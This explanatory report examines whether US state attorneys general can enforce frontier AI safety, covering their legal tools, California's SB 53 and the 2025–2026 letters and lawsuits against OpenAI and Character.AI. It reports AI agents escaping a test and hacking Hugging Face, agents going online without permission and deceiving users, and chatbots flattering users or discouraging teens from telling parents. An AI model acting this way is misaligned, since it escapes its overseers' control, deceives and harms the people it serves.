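# Can state attorneys general be allies for frontier AI safety?

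## What does a state attorney general do, and what would make one an ally for frontier AI safety?

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, who represents it in court, advises its agencies, and can investigate and sue companies in its name. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) counts 56, one for each state, the District of Columbia, and five territories. Most of their work has nothing to do with AI. But California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties if they fail. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under older, more general laws, four months after OpenAI's AI agents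 escaped from a test and hacked another company. Whether officials like Bonta can be allies for people who worry about AI catastrophes depends partly on their legal powers and partly on how they choose to use them.

### The office

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. The governor appoints one in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, while the legislature chooses by secret ballot in Maine and the state supreme court chooses in Tennessee. An elected attorney general runs on a separate ballot line from the governor, so the two may come from different parties and disagree publicly. In 2016 Roy Cooper, then attorney general of North Carolina, refused to defend a state law on bathroom use that the governor had signed, and the governor had to hire outside lawyers. MultiState, a government-relations firm, describes this case in its guide to the office and counts only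 two states, Alaska and Wyoming, where the governor can dismiss the attorney general at will.

A state attorney general represents the state and its residents as a whole. Someone who loses her savings to a fake investment site can file a complaint, but the attorney general does not become her lawyer. The office may decline the case or settle it on terms she dislikes.

A state attorney general decides which violations of the law to pursue, and that choice can shape policy without a new bill. In many states, the attorney general also has authority, inherited from English common law, to sue in the public interest even where no statute provides for the suit. By contrast, federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices nationally, have only the powers that Congress has granted them. State legislatures can restrict their attorneys general.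 In 2023, Indiana barred its attorney general from paying outside lawyers a share of the winnings, an arrangement that lets a small office afford a long case against a rich company.

Attorneys general are mostly not prosecutors. Lama (2019) pointed out in *State Attorneys General* that local prosecutors work inside the attorney general's office only in Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island, and that elsewhere the office may have little criminal jurisdiction. An AI developer can therefore expect a case from an attorney general to be civil.

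### The tools

Consumer protection is the core of that civil work. States have laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the attorney general enforces them. For example, the state can sue a car dealer who advertises cars as "accident-free" when he knows they have been in wrecks. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices, so breaking another law can also violate this one. Consumer protection law applies to AI safety because a developer's assurances about how carefully it tests its models are claims to the public, much like the dealer's.

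Before suing, an attorney general can send an investigative subpoena, a binding demand for documents or answers. If customers complain that a moving company holds their furniture until they pay extra, the office can demand two years of invoices and check. California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 as part of its inquiry into the July hack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The weakness of a subpoena is that the recipient may not answer it fully. Attorney General Bonta alleges in the lawsuit that followed that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). An OpenAI spokesperson said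 the company had engaged constructively with the office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or rights of a community. For example, a state can sue a plant whose fumes drift over a neighbourhood, even if the neighbours never bought anything from it. If an escaped AI agent breaks into a company's servers, that company is in much the same position, since it may have no dealings with the developer. If a court finds a nuisance, it can order whoever is responsible to end it, a remedy called abatement.

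An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. For example, a judge can forbid an unlicensed roofer to take more deposits, and a temporary injunction can do this while the case is pending. For catastrophic risk, this is probably the most valuable power on the list because a judge can act before the harm occurs, though the state must first persuade the judge that harm is likely.

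Civil penalties are fines that a court imposes outside criminal law, and their size depends on how the court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant in the OpenAI case. At that rate, a shop that mails a misleading leaflet to 10,000 homes could owe $2,500 if the mailing counts as one violation, or $25 million if each copy counts. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The companies with the heaviest duties under that law have revenues above $500 million a year, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

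Attorneys general also oversee charities, a less familiar part of the job. NAAG's *What Attorneys General Do* lists representing the public's interest in charitable trusts among the office's usual functions. If the directors of an animal shelter want to sell its building cheaply to one of themselves, the animals can't object and the donors may never find out, so the attorney general steps in. This duty matters for AI because OpenAI has a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, above the company that builds its models.

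Many cases end in a settlement, which can impose conditions such as yearly inspections as well as a fine. In the most famous example, the 1998 tobacco agreement worth $206 billion, cigarette makers also accepted lasting limits on their advertising. Attorneys general from both parties joined that litigation. Opioid cases later produced nearly $60 billion in settlements. Both are precedents for taking on a powerful industry, but in both the states acted after a very large number of people had died.

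The last tool has no legal force. Attorneys general write joint letters to companies or to Congress. A dozen of them might write to a phone company about robocalls, for example, before any one of them sues. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Department of Justice, 2025) reports that 36 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in November 2025 to drop a provision that would have displaced state AI laws. NAAG requires the same number, from both parties, before it will endorse legislation. A letter of that size is a warning that many offices might take stronger action.

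### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

"Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 defines it as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the AGORA document collection).

Catastrophic risk has numbers too. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

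- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, and neither does a risk from information the public can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

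California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of what people complain about. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself is terrible, but it falls far below the threshold. A thousand separate deepfake scams of $10,000 each total only $10 million, which is also too little, and they are not a single incident. An attorney general's office could spend all its time on AI and never work on catastrophic risk in this sense.

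People who worry about that kind of risk look to the states largely because, as of early December 2026, there is no comprehensive federal AI statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, a vote that Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists among several industry setbacks. Since then the federal moves against state laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) stresses that none of these is a statute.

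The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 for developers who train models above the same 10^26 threshold. The original version would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws survive. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which improves the prospects of her version, but nobody seems to expect a quick result. At a Washington panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive law within a year, while an industry representative expected some movement but questioned how much it would cover (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

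The states' claim to this subject is weaker than it may look. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on that panel, has sponsored a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. Yet even he said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association drew a similar line in November, with Washington handling risks of national and international scope and the states handling how people use AI in areas they already oversee. State attorneys general are acting where Congress has not, though many state politicians would prefer that Congress did.

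### What an ally would do

"Ally" is a vague word, and issuing a press release about AI dangers takes little effort. An attorney general could in principle take any of five kinds of action that would make a real difference to catastrophic risk.

1. Enforce safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Under SB 53 a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, and since nobody but the attorney general can recover the penalty, an inactive office would leave that rule with little behind it. The evidence to look for is an investigation or a lawsuit over a specific breach.

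2. Obtain information that the public lacks. Outsiders know about dangerous behaviour inside AI companies mostly from what the companies publish. A subpoena can go further, and so can a court case, in which each side can demand evidence from the other. Under SB 53 incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests, so it also matters whether an attorney general makes any findings public.

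3. Bind a company's governance. This means enforceable terms on who controls the company and who can stop a dangerous project. Charity oversight and settlements are the natural routes. A promise counts for much more here if the attorney general can go to court when the company breaks it.

4. Win orders that reduce risk before harm occurs. An injunction that required better containment of AI agents during tests would qualify. A fine for last year's accident would not, except so far as it frightened the company into changing its practices. This is the hardest of the five, since a judge would have to accept both the danger and the remedy.

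5. Support stronger law. Attorneys general propose bills, advise legislatures and write to Congress. Bonta sponsored a 2025 California law that puts warning labels on social media for children, so the route exists. The question is whether anyone uses it for frontier models.

An attorney general might do well on one of these and achieve nothing on the others. For example, suing over a misleading safety claim could uncover a great deal of information without changing the company's testing.

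### Offices that answer complaints

The main reason for doubt is that consumer protection work usually begins after someone has suffered a loss. People complain, a lawyer notices that many complaints name the same firm, and the office then has witnesses and a sum of money to recover. People don't file complaints about catastrophes that have not happened. When Bonta argued for state AI powers in November 2025, his examples were deepfake scams, chatbots that drive people towards self-harm, and sexual roleplay with children. By the time he sued OpenAI over the hack, at least eight states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users.

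Elections have the same effect. The office is a common route to becoming governor, and three sitting attorneys general were elected governor in 2024. Voters can understand a grieving parent at a press conference more easily than a breach of a document about biological risk thresholds. Elections also make any alliance temporary. Democrats won the attorney general's office in five new states in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and the priorities of those offices may change as a result.

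Attorneys general may not act before harm occurs, but the doubt is more about their habits and incentives than about the law. A court can stop a nuisance that endangers a community before the worst happens, and a false statement about compliance with a safety framework violates SB 53 even if no one gets hurt. Finding the violation is harder, because someone in the office has to look for it. SB 53 partly addresses this by barring frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the attorney general, so the office could learn of the danger before a disaster. But the rule covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it helps only if one of them decides to report.

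## What have attorneys general mostly done about AI?

Most of the AI work by attorneys general has concerned what chatbots tell people, especially children. They began with joint letters and moved to lawsuits in 2026. They have done less work on runaway AI, and started it only after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

### Letters about chatbots

Attorneys general focused on harm to children from early on. In 2023, a coalition of 54 states and territories asked Congress to create an expert commission on the use of AI to exploit children through sexual abuse material, according to a later California Department of Justice release. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to 12 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that held sexual conversations with children. Meta's internal documents had allowed its assistants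 to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025).

Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, followed up with OpenAI alone, meeting the company and then writing to its board in September 2025. Their letter cited news reports that linked chatbot conversations to recent suicides. They had unusual leverage over OpenAI because both offices were reviewing its planned corporate restructuring. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* quotes their reminder to the board that safety measures had to come before any benefit to humanity. Later that month Bonta said that a talk with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left him "encouraged", according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance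 on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

The next joint letter, in December 2025, came from 42 attorneys general and covered adults as well. It addressed "sycophantic and delusional" output, meaning replies that flatter users, agree with their false beliefs or feed an unhealthy attachment. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the signatories cited at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part, including two teenage suicides and a murder-suicide. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Massachusetts and West Virginia led the letter. California is not among the signatories listed in the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025).

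This letter was a fair guide to what came next. Seven of the 42 signatories had sued OpenAI by the end of November 2026.

### The Grok investigation

In January 2026 Bonta opened an investigation into reports of nonconsensual sexually explicit images on the social network X that people had made with xAI's model Grok. A woman in such an image may never have used the product, unlike a teenager who confides in a chatbot.

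Bonta's Grok investigation has produced little in public. When the California Attorney General's Office summarised its AI work after serving its subpoena on OpenAI in the autumn, it mentioned that he had opened the inquiry but reported no result.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

In January 2026, Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters, accusing it of "preying on children" and leading them into self-harm. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May over chatbots that allegedly posed as doctors. *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children* (Gold, 2026) reports that Character.AI responded that safety is its highest priority and that it takes "robust steps" to make clear that its characters are not real people. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it later asked for a court order to stop OpenAI from developing its technology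 during the case.

The largest group of suits came on 14 October 2026, when eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own state court. *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (Associated Press, 2026) lists the eight and gives the total as "at least eight states". All eight allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, but they emphasize different things.

- Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or the authorities about it.
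- Arkansas alleges that ChatGPT has repeatedly given unsafe answers to people who rely on it for important decisions.
- Idaho alleges that OpenAI's assurances won the public's trust, which the company turned into more users, more personal data and more revenue.
- Iowa alleges that OpenAI gave no proper warnings about false medical advice or replies that encourage self-harm, and adds a separate count over its testing of autonomous agents.
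- Kansas describes agents that went online without permission, hacked other companies and coordinated to deceive their users.
- Montana adds a privacy claim, because state law requires a parent's consent before a company processes the data of a child under 13.
- Nebraska relies on its Consumer Protection Act and on a newer law about designing online services for children.
- West Virginia sued eight separate OpenAI entities and alleges that the company profited by abandoning safety.

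Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states share the same lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. For instance, the phrase "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" appears in both West Virginia's filing (Common Dreams, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*) and Idaho's (Outlook India, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*). The complaints are therefore weaker evidence than they might seem that eight offices have thought hard about AI. They are better evidence of agreement across parties, since Arizona's Kris Mayes is a Democrat and the other seven attorneys general are Republicans.

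Much of the legal theory comes from earlier cases against social media companies. Bernard and Hendrix trace two of the main arguments to the states' litigation against Meta, which ended in a large settlement in August 2026. The arguments are that the company designed its product to build dependency and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

The count of eight was already out of date when California sued OpenAI on 16 November, because Florida and Texas had also sued. Texas filed in late October under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, alleging that OpenAI had released an undertrained product without adequate guardrails (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). Oregon sued the day after California. Eleven states are now suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, and California is the twelfth state with a case against the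 company.

### The principal actions

The table covers actions against AI companies and one letter to Congress about large models. It leaves out letters that only opposed federal limits on state law. Attorneys general first responded to the Hugging Face hack with a letter from 15 of them, described in the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and a subpoena that the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced three weeks later.

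| Date | State or coalition | Company | Harm alleged | Law or tool | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | 44 attorneys general | 12 AI companies | Sexual conversations with children | Joint letter | No legal force |
| Sept 2025 | California, Delaware | OpenAI | Harmful conversations with children | Letter, backed by charity oversight | Talks followed |
| Dec 2025 | 42 attorneys general | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Character.AI and others | Flattering and delusional replies | Joint letter | No legal force |
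| Jan 2026 | California | xAI | Sexual images made without consent | Investigation | No result announced by autumn |
| Jan 2026 | Kentucky | Character.AI | Self-harm by children | Civil suit | Suit filed |
| May 2026 | Pennsylvania | Character.AI | Chatbots posing as doctors | Civil suit | Suit filed |
| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI | Harm to children, help to violent users | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability | Pending |
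| Aug 2026 | 15 attorneys general | OpenAI | Hugging Face hack | Joint letter | No legal force |
| Aug 2026 | Alabama | OpenAI | Hugging Face hack | Subpoena | Investigation announced |
| Late summer 2026 | Bipartisan coalition including California | None (sent to Congress) | Dangers of large AI models | Joint letter | No federal statute |
| Sept 2026 | California | OpenAI | Cyber incidents and risks | Subpoena | Lawsuit followed |
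| 14 Oct 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | OpenAI | Harm to children and other users, deception, rogue agents | Consumer protection, public nuisance, some privacy law | Pending |
| Oct 2026 | Texas | OpenAI | Deception, harm to minors | Consumer protection | Pending |
| 16 Nov 2026 | California | OpenAI | Unsafe development, Hugging Face hack | Public nuisance, deception | Pending |
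| 17 Nov 2026 | Oregon | OpenAI | Harm to children | Consumer protection, negligence, unjust enrichment, public nuisance | Pending |

Ten of the 15 rows mainly concern children or consumers. The other five mainly concern AI agents that break out or the dangers of the largest models, and all five date from after the July hack. The imbalance is much greater if each state's lawsuit counts separately, because 13 of the 14 suits are mainly about chatbots and their users, and only California's is mainly about how a company develops its models.

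Even the five rows count as catastrophic risk only loosely. The hack involved an AI system that evaded its developer's control, which is one of the routes to catastrophe in SB 53's definition, but it was too small to count as a catastrophe under that law. But the number of suits understates attorneys general's interest in runaway AI, because several of the October complaints also criticize OpenAI over its agents.

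### From a safety claim to a violation

In one example of this kind of lawsuit, Oregon Attorney General Dan Rayfield sued six OpenAI entities in a state court in Portland. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) lists five claims. Two are under Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act, and the other three allege negligence, public nuisance and unjust enrichment. Under the trade practices claims, a statement about safety can itself violate the law.

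They begin with something the company told the public. Rayfield alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe for children and then launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with supposedly stronger safeguards. Parents choosing an app for a 14-year-old might rely on those claims.

The state then has to show that the claim was false or misleading. Oregon cites tests in which Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, gave ChatGPT for Teens more than 200 prompts that warranted a crisis response. In 25% of cases, the reply offered no help, not even a hotline number. According to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the state also alleges that teenagers can easily get around the safeguards and that the product did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide or eating disorders.

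How specific the claim was matters a great deal. OpenAI has said that keeping communities safe is a "top priority". A court may treat that as a statement of good intentions, which is hard to disprove. A claim that a product suits 13-year-olds is easier to test. OpenAI can also answer that it never promised perfection. After the October suits, its spokesperson said that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections matched to a user's age.

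To prove deception, the state does not have to show that anyone died, and it would usually not need to find a parent who believed the claim and lost money, because the offence is misleading the public. Rayfield said in an interview that no specific incident in Oregon had led him to sue, according to the story KLCC carried. The complaint does describe deaths elsewhere, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and these support the allegation that the product was dangerous.

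To win civil penalties, Oregon must also prove that the violations were willful. The complaint therefore quotes Altman, who has said publicly that people rely on ChatGPT too much and that this "feels really bad" to him. The state wants to show that OpenAI knew about the problem but kept selling the product to teenagers.

Rayfield asks for an order that OpenAI stop "misrepresenting the safety and age-appropriateness" of both versions of ChatGPT and disclose the harms they pose to children, according to Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*. KLCC reports that he also wants stronger safeguards. He is seeking at least $2.035 billion in damages for the alleged negligence and nuisance. That figure looks open to challenge because it reportedly depends on how many Oregon children use ChatGPT or have access to it, and a child with access has not necessarily been harmed.

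An order against deception is limited as a safety measure because a company can comply by changing only what it says. If OpenAI stopped calling ChatGPT suitable for teenagers and published a frank list of its dangers, it might end the deception without changing the chatbot. The negligence and nuisance claims matter more for safety because they concern the product itself and the harm it does.

The same steps would work for a statement about catastrophic risk, such as a developer's claim that it tests its agents in a sealed environment. If an attorney general believed the environment was not fully sealed, the state would again need a specific claim, proof that it was misleading, and evidence of what the company knew. The proof would be much harder to get, because only the developer and those it admits can examine a private test, whereas anyone can type 200 prompts into ChatGPT and count the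 bad answers. The attorney general would need documents, a cooperative insider or an incident too big to hide.

### Demands that resemble frontier safety measures

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to demand that chatbot companies adopt outside audits, incident reporting and safety testing before release, all of which would be familiar to people who work on catastrophic risk. The attorneys general were worried about flattery and delusions, so an auditor would look for, for example, a chatbot that tells a paranoid man his neighbours really are spying on him. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon or escape from its developer takes different skills, but it follows the same principle of checking for danger before the public uses the product.

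Bonta supported a California bill, AB 1064, that applied this principle to children. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot, which simulates a lasting relationship, unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging a child to hurt himself. A chatbot could fail this test without ever having caused such harm. Penalties would have reached $25,000 per violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California has since passed another children's safety law for companion chatbots, SB 1119, which Bonta's office says it is ready to enforce once it takes effect.

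In the October suits, Bernard and Hendrix report, the states also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research as part of a false appearance of safety. This argument matters beyond chatbots because it treats a promise about safety research, like one about parental controls, as something that can mislead consumers. A court may doubt that people choose a chatbot because of its maker's safety research, so the pledge probably works better as supporting evidence than as a violation on its own.

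The requested orders go even further. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Arkansas wants the court to halt OpenAI's testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the October suits also seek to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Few safety advocates would ask for much more. But researchers do not agree on how to show that a model is aligned with human values, and a judge hearing a case about teenagers and chatbots would struggle to decide whether a company had done it. Asking for an order also takes little effort, and states often ask for more than they expect to win.

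OpenAI has not offered to accept these terms in its public replies to the suits. It has instead introduced parental controls and a tool that predicts a user's age, and worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive conversations. These changes do some of what the attorneys general asked for, though Oregon says they do not work well enough. OpenAI also says it wants to work with the states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry", so it is in effect declining special conditions for itself.

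OpenAI signed a voluntary safety pact with other AI companies at the White House in September 2026. Its terms include an external auditor, so the company is willing to accept at least one of these measures in principle. The pact is not legally enforceable, so an attorney general could not sue OpenAI simply for breaking it. But states might argue that signing it was a public promise, and that a company that ignored the promise deceived its customers.

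## What can attorneys general enforce under SB 53 and similar laws, and have they done so?

A developer's breach of the White House pact could at most help a state prove deception. California's SB 53 goes further by making some of a developer's own promises about catastrophic risk legally binding. In the best-documented accusation, made in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had not followed its own safety framework. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

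### Who the law covers

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A lab with no sales of its own therefore qualifies if a company with $2 billion in sales controls it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes a few duties on every frontier developer and the rest only on large ones, but its penalties apply only to large developers. For example, a start-up that has raised enough money to train a very large model but has hardly any customers must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. SB 53 provides no fine if it violates either duty. The attorney general might still sue over the violation under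 the Unfair Competition Law, but a court would have to accept that use of the law.

### What a developer must publish

The safety framework that a large developer must publish and follow has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying mitigations when a model reaches them;
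- reviewing those mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using outside parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through its internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
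- managing the risk from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight.

SB 53 requires companies to describe their safety practices, but it does not set how dangerous a model may be, which tests a company must run or how often outside checks must happen.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer may therefore weaken its framework, for example by raising the threshold at which it treats a model as dangerous and explaining that its understanding has improved. It may not leave the strict version online for months while following a looser one.

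Developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer need only list the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. Many companies already publish a "system card" at launch describing a model's tests and safeguards, and a system card that includes the required information satisfies the law.

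A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so it can use its most capable model internally for months without publishing one. Instead, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This gap matters in practice because one of the two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July was unreleased.

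Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years, so an attorney general who doubted the explanation could demand that version.

### False statements and broken promises

Every frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer must also tell the truth about whether it follows its framework. A company would probably break these rules if it announced that outside experts had tested whether its new model could help with bioweapons, when they had tested only last year's model.

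A developer has a defence for a false statement if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The defence doesn't cover a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework. That failure breaks the law even if the developer honestly misread the framework, although its honesty might lower the penalty. In principle, this makes a breach of the framework easier to prove than a lie. SB 53 also adds most to attorneys general's powers here, because they could already sue over lies.

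### Incidents, and who hears about them

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

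The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the name suggests. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not qualify. An escaped agent that spent a week breaking into companies' servers would not qualify either, unless someone was injured, the damage was catastrophic, or the agent had deceived its developer in the way described above. Any argument that the Hugging Face hack was reportable would probably have to rely on deception of that kind.

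A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that SB 53 does not define "discover". A developer might argue that the clock starts when its investigation reaches a conclusion, rather than when an engineer first notices something odd in the logs. Mondaq also reports that in the law's early days, the Office had not yet released its official reporting system and instead gave contact details on its website.

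| Information | Who provides it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | At or before a model's release |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
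| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Police or another appropriate authority | Within 24 hours |
| Report of a danger or a violation | Safety staff, if they choose | Attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company | Any time |
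| Anonymized summary of incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature and governor | Yearly from January 2027 |
| Anonymized summary of employees' reports | Attorney general | Legislature and governor | Yearly from January 2027 |

Under SB 53, the most sensitive information goes to the Office of Emergency Services, but the attorney general holds the power to sue. The office may share incident reports with appropriate state agencies, but it does not have to send them to the attorney general. The provision allowing that sharing does not mention the summaries of internal risk, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know.

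A developer that discovers an incident and doesn't report it has broken the law and owes a penalty, but the Office of Emergency Services has no report to pass on. The attorney general would have to hear of the incident from a journalist, an employee or the victim.

### Employees who report

Employees are the only source of information that SB 53 connects directly to the attorney general. Safety staff can report any violation of SB 53 as well as dangers from catastrophic risk. An engineer who knows that her company skipped a test it had promised in its framework needs only reasonable cause to believe that this broke the law. She does not have to show that it put anyone in danger.

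SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place to protect other employees, such as an accountant who finds a misleading safety report.

SB 53 helps safety employees sue over retaliation. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can issue an injunction to protect her while the case is pending, and an appeal does not suspend the injunction. However, the $1 million penalty does not cover retaliation, so this part of the law depends mostly on employees willing to sue.

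Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except when an officer or director is accused. These quarterly disclosures could help the state prove in a lawsuit years later what the company's leaders knew.

### What a violation costs

The penalty depends on how severe the violation was, up to a cap of $1 million. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, the watchdog behind the February complaint. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

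The number of violations affects the total penalty more than the $1 million cap on each one. If a required safeguard is missing for 100 days, SB 53 does not make clear whether the developer has committed one violation or 100, so a court could set the penalty at $1 million or $100 million. Even $100 million is about two days of revenue for a developer taking in $20 billion a year.

SB 53 does not itself let the attorney general stop a release or make a company install a missing safeguard. To do that, the state would have to use the Unfair Competition Law or public nuisance law, under which a judge can order changes. A company probably has more to fear from the lawsuit than from the fine, because the state could demand internal documents, and a finding that the company broke its own safety rules would matter to customers, investors and anyone else considering a suit.

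### Easy to meet and easy to cite

SB 53 holds the companies it covers to rules they write themselves, and the companies are aware of this. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, but it designated a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 and kept the older policy as a voluntary one.

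Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy a commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic had chosen a different document as its SB 53 framework, so the attorney general could hardly treat the change as a breach of that framework.

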